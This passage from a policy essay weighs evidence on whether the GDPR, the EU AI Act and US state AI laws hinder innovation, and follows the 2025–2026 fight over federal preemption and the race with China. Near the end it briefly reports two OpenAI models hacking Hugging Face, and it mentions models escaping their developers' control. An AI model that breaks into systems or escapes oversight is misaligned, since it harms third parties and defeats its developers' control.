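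Estimates of the fall in investment vary widely. AdExchanger, citing the published version, reported a relative drop of 36 per cent. The early version reported 17.6 per cent fewer deals and 39.6 per cent less money in each, which together would mean a fall of about half. But it also put the loss in total funding at $3.38 million against an average of $23.18 million (per week, for each state and broad type of technology), or only 15 per cent. A few very large deals could explain the difference, since they keep the total up while the typical deal shrinks. The direction of the effect seems much more certain than any one of these percentages.

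Another weakness of the comparison is that it can overstate Europe's loss. If an investor moved money from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, Europe would lose a deal and the United States would gain one, so the measured gap would be twice the European loss. The study can't distinguish a high *m* in the first section's model, where work moves abroad, from a low *m*, where it stops. The comparison could also understate the loss, because the GDPR burdened American firms with European customers too.

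*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, supports the idea that some investors pulled back. It found that after the GDPR, American investors less often led European funding rounds or financed them alone. The lead investors in completed rounds were also geographically closer to the companies they backed. Foreign investors may prefer to let someone nearby judge a start-up's legal risk.

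### French firms with 49 employees

The clearest evidence on how regulation affects innovation comes from labour law. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to compare firms that are nearly the same size but expect different burdens if they grow.

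The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Some other difference between the firms could explain this, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what happens when a firm's export markets suddenly grow. Most firms innovate more, but those just below the threshold respond much less, apparently because successful innovation would push them over it. The economists estimate that the rules work like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

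The drop below the threshold was observed in the data, while the national figure was estimated with an economic model. Neither includes what workers gain from the committees. The harm was also confined to incremental patents. Firms that were going to cross the threshold anyway seem to have preferred big inventions that would take them well past 50 employees. However, an earlier comparison between countries found that job-protection laws reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, so the evidence on which type suffers is mixed.

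### Does the evidence apply to AI?

These studies concern privacy and labour rules, and their findings apply much better to some AI companies than to others. Advertising brought in about two-thirds of app revenue, and the GDPR restricted the data that made the advertising valuable. The regulation drove out apps that earned too little to be worth updating. A study of abandoned phone apps is weak evidence about whether a frontier developer with billions in revenue would stop training models.

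Start-ups that build products on those models more closely resemble the companies that Jia and colleagues found lost the most funding, because many are new, depend on data and sell to consumers. If the AI Act does similar damage, the first sign will probably be small companies that investors never fund, which are easy to miss in a count of AI companies that left Europe.

The French results are relevant to how legislators write exemptions. The EU has now extended some of the AI Act's relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, called small mid-caps. This helps the firms it covers, but a firm just below the new limit may still have a reason to stay small. The same could happen below SB 53's revenue threshold, although a company close to that threshold would give up a lot by staying under it just to avoid publishing a safety framework.

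### Products that reached Europe late

The most visible drawback of European rules has been delayed access to AI products. Several companies launched products elsewhere but held them back from the EU, usually citing the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open their systems to competitors.

| Product | First launch | Arrival in the EU | Approximate wait | Law at issue |
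|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | GDPR |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act |

All four eventually arrived, though Meta's assistant had fewer features than the American version. Apple's tool for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, by contrast, was still unavailable in the EU at the end of 2025, more than a year after its release. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models, published in September 2024, did not allow companies or individuals based in the EU to use them.

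The table probably exaggerates the part that the law's wording played. Companies often release products in stages, and a company that is fighting a law has a reason to blame it. Google launched Bard in Britain in March 2023, although Britain had kept nearly all of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The regulator's attitude and the company's caution must have mattered as well. (Italy had also just shown that a data-protection authority could block ChatGPT.)

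None of these delays came from the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. The delays are good evidence that European rules postpone the use of AI products in Europe by months, and occasionally by more than a year, but they are no evidence that the rules delayed any invention.

### The campaign to stop the clock

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and leaves most other systems alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Its strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

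In June 2025, when only the Act's bans and some general provisions were in effect, Poland proposed a pause and the Czech government asked for a delay of at least two years. The US Chamber of Commerce supported Poland. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the Chamber, said the Act's demands were "already penalizing developers and small businesses". Firms may well have been paying lawyers to prepare, but nearly all of the obligations had yet to take effect. Sifted reported that dozens of start-ups and investors published their own letter that month.

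The best-known appeal came in early July, when 46 executives signed a letter titled "Stop the Clock", according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). They asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The letter, as posted on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website, contains both the inevitability claim and the fragility claim. The executives wrote that, like steam power and the internet, "AI will redefine entire economic domains". They also warned about Europe's competitiveness and wrote that complex regulation "puts Europe’s AI ambitions at risk".

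These claims are consistent because only the second is about Europe. The executives also accepted that AI needs "simplified and practical regulation" and did not argue that regulation would have no effect, an argument Hirschman called the futility thesis.

Many of the signatories run companies that mostly use AI rather than develop it. Besides the French developer Mistral, the list includes the airline Lufthansa, the supermarket chain Carrefour and the sugar producer Südzucker. Their complaint was largely about diffusion, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense of people and organisations using a technology. The high-risk rules would mainly affect that use.

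The European Commission, the EU's executive, at first refused to delay the law. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July that "there is no stop the clock", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told the IAPP that a delay would be acceptable, but that a long one could deprive the law of the momentum it needed to work. His warning implies that regulation itself is fragile, and supporters of strict rules might take it more seriously than they usually take claims of fragility.

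In September, Mario Draghi joined the calls for a partial pause. The former head of the European Central Bank had written an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness a year earlier. Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, said the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications" and that most major developers had signed the codes of practice. But he wanted the high-risk stage paused "until we better understand the drawbacks". The difficulty is that some drawbacks will become visible only once the rules apply. Draghi also preferred to judge models after release, by their real-world effects.

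### The delay and what remains in force

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The Council, which represents member governments, gave final approval to the AI part on 29 June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

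| Rule | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | February 2025 | Took effect on time |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Took effect on time, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content by systems already on the market | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2026 |
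| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | Added, from December 2026 |

The executives therefore got a sixteen-month delay for most high-risk systems and no delay for general-purpose models. The Commission can now fine the developers of those models up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fines under SB 53 are far smaller.

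Legislators presented the change as a matter of competitiveness. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, a Cypriot minister said it would help innovation and growth "to thrive in the single market". Lobbying was part of the reason for the change, but another was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept up to date by its research service, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk AI in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. A company can reasonably object to a rule that lacks instructions for following it, even if it would have no trouble with the finished rule.

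Raposo (2026), a critic of what she sees as overregulation, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, because the high-risk duties will be just as demanding when they take effect. The heads of seven large European companies complained more broadly in 2026 that "Europe is still debating regulation" while others had moved on to using AI in robots and factories, The Stack reported. The delay does little to end that debate, and the part of the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR was still going through the legislature in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

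Nobody can yet say whether the high-risk rules would have done the damage the executives predicted. The rules for general-purpose models are a partial test, and Draghi's remarks suggest they began smoothly. Mistral, which signed the letter, was still building its models in Paris in 2026.

### Do rules explain Europe's lag?

Europe has far fewer large technology companies than the United States, and people on both sides of the Atlantic blame regulation. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* that governments underestimate "how easy it is to choke innovation". He argues that EU digital rules since the 1990s slowed Europe's growth and that this is why it "lacks both tech giants and unicorns" (start-ups worth at least $1 billion). US Vice President JD Vance told the EU in 2025 that its rules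 had made it "late to the race" in AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

Lewis overstates his case. Europe has many unicorns, and several of them, including Mistral and the German software company Celonis, signed the "Stop the Clock" letter. He also supports his claim by comparing growth in France and Germany with growth in China, which was much poorer in the 1990s and had far more room to catch up. He criticises AI rules for addressing predicted harms, arguing that people are bad at predicting technology, but he himself predicts that the AI Act could lock Europe out of further growth.

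Draghi says the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent for EU firms compared with American ones. The effect on a company depends on the share of its spending that goes on data. If data makes up a twentieth of its costs, its total costs rise by 1 per cent, which is unwelcome but unlikely to determine where the next company like Google emerges.

The best-known reply to this view comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that more basic features of the American system explain America's lead. American start-ups can raise money in much deeper capital markets. They can sell to a huge market that shares one language and, mostly, one set of commercial laws, while European founders have to expand country by country. American bankruptcy law makes it easier for founders to try again after failing,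 and American companies have been better at attracting talented people from abroad.

Her argument is now part of the American debate too. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025) shows that Democrats entered her paper into the record when a subcommittee discussed AI regulation in May 2025. Republicans entered a letter from Engine, a group that represents start-ups, which put the AI Act's initial compliance cost at over $200,000. By Engine's figures, that would be about four months of resources for a very young start-up. But the estimate dates from 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, and most start-ups do not build high-risk systems.

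The timing supports Bradford's argument. Amazon, Google and Facebook were already dominant when the GDPR took effect, so the law cannot be the reason they are American. Lewis could point to the EU's first data-protection law, from 1995, but its penalties were much weaker.

Bradford's explanation doesn't refute the GDPR studies. Europe's bankruptcy laws and divided market did not change when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, so they can't easily explain why European venture deals fell relative to American ones just afterwards. Jia and colleagues measured how much that one law widened the gap, while Bradford's account addresses why the gap is large.

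A rough calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose that without the GDPR Europe would attract €100 of venture capital for every €500 in the United States. If the law cuts Europe's amount by 36 per cent, to €64, the gap grows from €400 to €436. The GDPR would then have done serious harm to European start-ups while accounting for only about 8 per cent of the gap.

The word "regulation" also confuses the argument, because bankruptcy, immigration, securities and French labour laws are regulation too. Someone who accepts Bradford's whole list could still say that Europe's laws hold back its technology companies, but they would want to change the laws on that list rather than the data and AI rules. Draghi, who asks for simpler and more uniform rules across the EU, partly agrees with Bradford.

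Comparing EU member states could provide better evidence. The GDPR and the AI Act apply in all of them, so these laws can't by themselves explain why some produce many more start-ups than others. Bradford's case would be stronger if those differences closely followed the supply of venture capital or the treatment of bankrupt founders, and Lewis's would be stronger if start-ups did worse where regulators enforce the same law more strictly.

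A start-up that moves to California must still follow both laws if it keeps its European customers, so a founder who moves but still sells in Europe is probably looking for money or staff. A founder who moves and gives up the European market may be escaping the rules. Unlike a European start-up, an American one can grow at home before dealing with European law, and a count of departures would miss that advantage.

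The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules has created a natural experiment on whether they deter investment. The rules will apply to software that screens job applicants from December 2027, but not to much other business software. Researchers could compare investment in start-ups making each kind of software, in Europe and the United States, before and after the postponement and again when the rules apply. If the rules are as damaging as the executives said, investment in European hiring software should have recovered once the delay looked certain, and should fall again as the new date approaches.

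## The fight over blocking US state AI laws, 2025–2026

American officials took the complaint about European rules to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told world leaders and executives there that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Dmitracova, *Excessive regulation could ‘kill’ AI industry, JD Vance tells government leaders*). He also put AI on par with the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*).

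Vance rejected at least one claim of inevitability about AI, though people who compare AI to steam power usually mean that nobody can hold it back. CIO Dive quotes him refusing to see AI as something that "will inevitably automate away our labor force". This fits his warning that regulation could kill the AI industry, since a government with that power could presumably also steer the industry.

Congress had passed no general AI law, so most of the domestic rules that worried the administration came from the states. The administration sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Congress can also bar states from regulating something while setting no federal rules for it, and the administration's allies tried that first.

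### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI models or automated decisions, including laws they had already passed. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed that states comply with the moratorium to receive a share of federal broadband money.

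Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then turned against it. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill.

That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose. The vote shows that the proposal lacked a majority, but it is weak evidence of how many senators believed that state laws would hurt AI.

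The moratorium's supporters mostly argued that fifty different sets of rules would be unworkable. That is an argument for a single set of rules, which the moratorium did not provide. In a letter in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's records, more than thirty start-up founders endorsed the moratorium as "an opportunity for a reset" and hoped that Congress would then quickly write clear national standards. But the moratorium would have freed companies from state laws for ten years, so those that wanted a federal law mainly for that purpose would have had much less reason to ask for one.

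### "We can't stop it"

Three weeks after the vote, President Trump gave a speech on AI in Washington. He signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and to finance technology exports, according to Michigan Public's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). In Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he calls the industry "a beautiful baby that's born". He said that "we have to" grow the baby and let it thrive, and added, "We can't stop it," whether with politics or with foolish or stupid rules.

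"We can't stop it" can mean that stopping AI is impossible, as in "we can't stop the tide", or that we must not stop it, as in "you can't leave a baby alone in the bath". The first meaning is the inevitability claim. People rarely forbid what nobody could do, so the second meaning implies that rules could stop AI, which is close to the fragility claim.

The rest of the speech favours the second meaning. The sentence before the remark is about what "we have to" do for the baby. Trump also singled out foolish rules and went on to ask for "brilliant" ones, a distinction he wouldn't need if no rules could stop AI. About a minute earlier, he had warned against letting "individual smaller units", apparently the states, stop it, "because that's the only thing that can stop it". He also told the executives in the audience that "you can't have one state holding you up", which can only mean that this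 shouldn't happen.

Some evidence supports the other meaning, since Trump does sometimes use "can't" for things he considers impossible. He said that AI companies can't pay for every article their models learn from because "it's not doable". He also said "absolutely unstoppable" in the speech, but he was describing America's triumph, which he expected "with the help of many of the people in this room". That prediction assumed the country would do what he recommended.

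Trump therefore most likely meant that states could do serious damage to American AI and shouldn't be allowed to. But a listener could easily take him to mean that AI is unstoppable. A speaker doesn't have to choose between the two claims, because both lead to the same advice about state laws. If someone asks why California's laws matter when AI is unstoppable, the speaker can answer that state laws could do serious damage.

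Comparing AI to a baby suggests a way to reconcile the two claims. A healthy newborn will grow up unless somebody harms or neglects it. Likewise, AI may develop rapidly if governments leave it alone and still be vulnerable to bad rules. But anyone who takes this position has to give up the claim that AI will arrive *whatever* governments do.

### From the defence bill to the December order

In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was trying to add preemption to a defence bill that Congress had to pass. Blackburn and other Republicans objected, and the final bill left it out.

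On 8 December, Trump again described AI as an infant. *Trump Calls for 'One Rulebook' on Artificial Intelligence Over State Plans* (Costeines, 2025) quotes his post, which said that America was "beating ALL COUNTRIES" but that state rules would end this, and that AI "WILL BE DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY". This is as strong a claim that AI is fragile as any politician has made, and it lacks the ambiguity of his July remarks.

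He also complained that companies couldn't be expected "to get 50 Approvals every time they want to do something", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025). But the best-known state laws, including California's SB 53, require plans, reports and assessments from developers, and don't require them to get permission to release a model.

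Trump signed the order on 11 December. A president can't cancel state laws by decree, so the text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), works indirectly:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list lose part of their federal broadband funding, as far as federal law allows.
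- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants. A state could keep its money by agreeing not to enforce its law.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal law on deception overrides state rules about what models tell people.
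- Two of the president's advisers must draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws.

The order bars the draft law from overriding state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the draft, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law. However, The Record reported that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the focus was on "excessive and onerous" laws.

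Critics pointed out that the order, like the moratorium, offered nothing to replace the state laws. *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says the order took no specific positions on AI beyond removing barriers, encouraging adoption and working with Congress on a "minimally burdensome" standard.

The states kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that December, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January. If the order scared some legislatures into dropping bills, the effect would be hard to see, for the same reason it is hard to count the products a regulation prevents.

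### What would fifty sets of rules cost?

The founders' letter counted more than 600 state AI bills in 2025 as of May. By December, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the number above 1,000. Neither document counts the bills that became law. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, so roughly nine in ten bills had failed or were still pending.

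Many of the measures also put little or no burden on a typical AI company. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which opposed the moratorium, told the House committee that state legislation concentrated on consumer protection, deepfakes and governments' own use of AI. Kentucky, for instance, had just passed a law on how state agencies use AI. In another letter to Congress, the Arizona Technology Council admitted that its state had "taken only limited legislative action" and said it was worried about future proposals.

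Still, a hundred measures in one year is a lot, and start-ups have a problem if each one works differently. The founders wrote that an inconsistent patchwork "will break startups and small companies like ours". They gave no figures, but Engine, the start-up lobby, said in its own letter that start-ups already spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on privacy compliance, plus $15,000 to $60,000 each time a state adds or amends a privacy law. Engine also put a very young start-up's resources at about $50,000 a month.

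If a new state AI law costs a start-up about as much as a new privacy law, the damage to the start-up depends almost entirely on how many of the AI laws apply to it and differ enough to need separate work.

| Laws needing separate work | Cost | Months of a young start-up's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000–60,000 | 0.3–1.2 |
| 4 | $60,000–240,000 | 1.2–4.8 |
| 10 | $150,000–600,000 | 3–12 |
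| 50 | $750,000–3 million | 15–60 |

The founders' prediction is right for the start-ups in the table's bottom row, because few could spend more than a year's resources on lawyers before their product has made any money. For the companies in the top row, the laws are a minor burden. Even the highest cost in the table, $3 million, would be 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets SB 53's $500 million threshold.

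The calculation could err in either direction. Engine advocates for start-ups and produced the figures itself. But the figures measure the cost of adjusting an existing compliance programme, and a company starting from nothing would pay more. For Europe's AI Act, Engine cites EU-funded estimates of nearly $80,000 a year in continuing costs, on top of an initial cost that a think tank put at close to half a million dollars. Few American states, however, have passed anything comparable.

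The other unknown is how much the laws overlap. If one law requires incident reports within 72 hours and another within 15 days, a company that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Its compliance cost is roughly that of the stricter law, however many states pass similar laws. Costs add up only where laws use incompatible definitions, require different paperwork or contradict each other. New York's amendments brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53, so the frontier safety laws have tended to converge so far, but laws on hiring, insurance or chatbots may not.

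Trump made a different argument in July when he warned that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, they have a single set of rules, written by California. His argument is therefore not an objection to a patchwork of state laws, though it may be a good objection to the content of California's laws or to one state's power over the others.

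The order's complaint that some states regulate beyond their borders also conflicts with the prediction that state laws drive companies away. As in the dispute over SB 1047, leaving California helps a company only if the state's law doesn't apply beyond its borders, and in that case California isn't regulating the rest of the country. Both complaints can be partly true, but the more one is right, the weaker the other is.

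Cars are a useful precedent. California has set its own emissions standards since the 1960s, and carmakers sold millions of vehicles there every year. Trump made the comparison himself, but claimed that California's rules had made car production "almost impossible". Congress let other states follow either the federal standard or California's, so manufacturers faced at most two sets of rules. A similar compromise for AI would remove nearly all of the cost in the table's lower rows.

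### Colorado and the businesses that use AI

The only state law the December order criticises by name is Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024 despite stating reservations. As signed, the act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide whether a person gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance, medical care or similar things. Its purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful unequal treatment of, or impact on, legally protected groups.

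Suppose a bank in Denver buys software that another company built to score loan applicants. The act gave the bank and the software company different duties.

| Software company (developer) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination |
| Give the bank documentation on the system's data, limits and risks | Run a risk-management programme |
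| Publish a summary of its high-risk systems | Assess each system's impact every year and after major changes |
| Report discovered discrimination to the state and to customers | Tell applicants about the system, explain refusals, and offer a correction and an appeal |

The software company could write most of its documentation once and send it to every customer, while the bank had to repeat its assessments for every high-risk system and deal with each rejected applicant. A company training a frontier model had less to do than either, unless it marketed the model for such decisions. The fraction of AI development that the rule removes, *c* in the first section, would have been almost zero for frontier models and perhaps substantial for the use of AI in banks, hospitals and personnel departments.

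The lobbying reflected this. The Colorado Bankers Association and several chambers of commerce signed a letter asking the state's members of Congress for federal legislation. National associations of apartment owners, who may use software to screen tenants, wrote to the House committee too. (The Colorado letter ends with exactly the same sentence as the Arizona one, so they are probably the product of one campaign and shouldn't count as independent testimony.)

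Colorado exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the yearly assessments, which would have spared most small businesses the largest costs. But the threshold was almost the same as the French one that Aghion and colleagues studied, so it might have discouraged growth in the same way.

According to the order, the act "may even force AI models to produce false results". This has some basis if a lender has to make a score less accurate to treat groups more equally. But a loan refusal can't be true or false, and the act required reasonable care rather than equal results.

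Colorado's act had not taken effect when Trump signed the order, so it had no effects to measure. In a special session in August 2025, legislators had moved its start from February to the end of June 2026, after businesses and Polis pressed for changes. As in Europe, the people who predicted damage won a delay before anyone could check the prediction. The delay also suggests that a state can respond to complaints about cost without Congress taking away its power to regulate.

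### The states' reply

State officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. The House committee's records include objections from the National Association of Attorneys General, the National Conference of State Legislatures and a technology caucus in Virginia's legislature. They usually argue, as Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports, that they would welcome strong federal legislation, but states must be able to pass laws until it exists.

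People can make this argument and still accept that a patchwork of state laws is costly. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, told the broadcaster that a federal standard would be better than a patchwork, but criticised the legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 as too vague on jobs and on holding companies accountable. The disagreement is about whether federal rules should be in place before the state ones end. Congress's record on social media and AI gives people reason to doubt that it will act, and anyone who has that doubt has good reason to insist on the federal rules first.

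The Center for AI and Digital Policy proposed a federal floor, with states free to experiment with stricter rules. This would protect people in states that pass no AI laws of their own. It wouldn't satisfy the start-up founders, because rules above the floor would still differ from state to state.

### How Altman's position changed

Many of the companies asking for relief from state laws had asked for regulation two years earlier. The AI Now Institute's main example is Sam Altman, who told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, his company was lobbying against SB 1047. AI Now concludes that the industry's support for rules was superficial and disappeared once political power moved towards deregulation.

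OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is a weaker example than it looks. AI Now calls the bill a "minor safety provision", but it included yearly audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models. Altman had asked for federal licensing in 2023, and OpenAI argued in 2024 that frontier safety was a federal matter. A company can consistently want one national regulator and oppose a state one. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, since OpenAI publicly opposed the bill in August 2024, months before Trump won the election.

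Later events support AI Now much better. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the new administration for relief from state AI laws. That May, Altman told senators that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership. This contradicts his 2023 licensing proposal. Both the testimony and the proposal were about federal rules, so a preference for federal over state regulation can't explain the change.

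Altman might have changed his mind, or he might have decided in 2023 that proposing a licence was safe because nobody would adopt it. OpenAI has since moved back toward supporting stricter rules, asking California to strengthen SB 53 after two of its models hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Because that request followed an accident, it doesn't show that the company had wanted stricter rules all along. These shifts suggest that a company's forecast of how regulation will affect AI depends a good deal on when it makes the forecast.

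AI Now notes that Anthropic also changed its position, first opposing SB 1047 and then writing that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it added that it wasn't certain. Politicians did not split neatly by party over the fragility claim. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Newsom that they were "very concerned" about the bill's effect on California's innovation economy, and a year later Republicans such as Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium.

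### Preemption in 2026 and Anthropic's leaked draft

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years instead of ten, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in exchange, the federal government would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But the draft did address the main objection to the ten-year moratorium by replacing the state rules with a federal one. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

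In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models, but the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

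Anthropic's draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among them. Child safety and civil rights laws would survive. Hashim writes that the FRONTIER Act treated state laws much the same way, but that Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

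Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, argued that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law. He also noted that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but the draft would not require it to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. A judge would therefore have to consider the fragility argument in every case. The Commerce Department would surely tell the judge about the danger anyway, but instructions about what to weigh can decide a close case.

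Hashim also objects that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits". With state laws blocked, only Congress could tighten the rules. That rigidity is odd for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as soon as 2027. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

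The draft is hard to classify by the two claims. It includes a procedure for stopping a model, which assumes that governments can do so, and it treats developers as easy for a hostile government to hurt. Anthropic had some reason to think so, as the administration had already acted against it that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared that the government would be unable to enforce rules against everyone. His explanation seems plausible, though it doesn't make the missing standards easier to defend.

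In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) wrote that the leak put the company "on the defensive". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. By early December, Transformer reported that Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. Congress had still not passed any law preempting them.

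## The race with China

Supporters of preemption usually coupled their argument about compliance costs with a warning that China would overtake the United States if American companies had to slow down. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The law professor Abiri (2025) quotes him in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, alongside similar statements from OpenAI and Google.

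The race argument is that somebody will build advanced AI whatever Congress does, so American rules can affect only who builds it. This combines the inevitability and fragility claims. In the first section's model, a rule would reduce *s*, the American share of the work, without changing the timetable *T*, so the two claims are consistent.

The claims are consistent with each other, but they could still be false. This argument assumes that China would reach the same capabilities at nearly the same time even if American companies did less. It also assumes that the proposed rules would slow those companies enough to change who leads, and that a lead of some months or a couple of years is worth a great deal.

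Scott Alexander questions the value of a lead in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He points out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Being first would be decisive if AI could improve itself so fast that a rival six months behind never caught up, but Alexander thinks the developers would almost certainly lose control of such an AI. He also complains that people treat AI as an ordinary technology when somebody raises safety, but as a race they must win when somebody proposes a delay.

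A country whose models can break into networks that its rival's models can't would have a real advantage, even if it lasted only a year. Alexander grants that a lead might decide the outcome of a badly timed war. A lead is probably worth something, so it matters how much a safety law would reduce it.

### What a safety law costs

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Alexander 2025) gives a rough estimate for laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, based on the cost of testing models for dangerous abilities.

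He started with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, and guessed that their yearly budgets were $5 million and $15 million. Large companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million. He expected the next generation of models to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested multiplying by ten, which gives 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be the next demands.

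According to Alexander, the United States had about ten times as much compute as China. If American training costs rise by 1 per cent, the largest American model can be about 9.9 times the size of the largest Chinese one. With a 2 per cent rise, the ratio is 9.8, the figure he gives.

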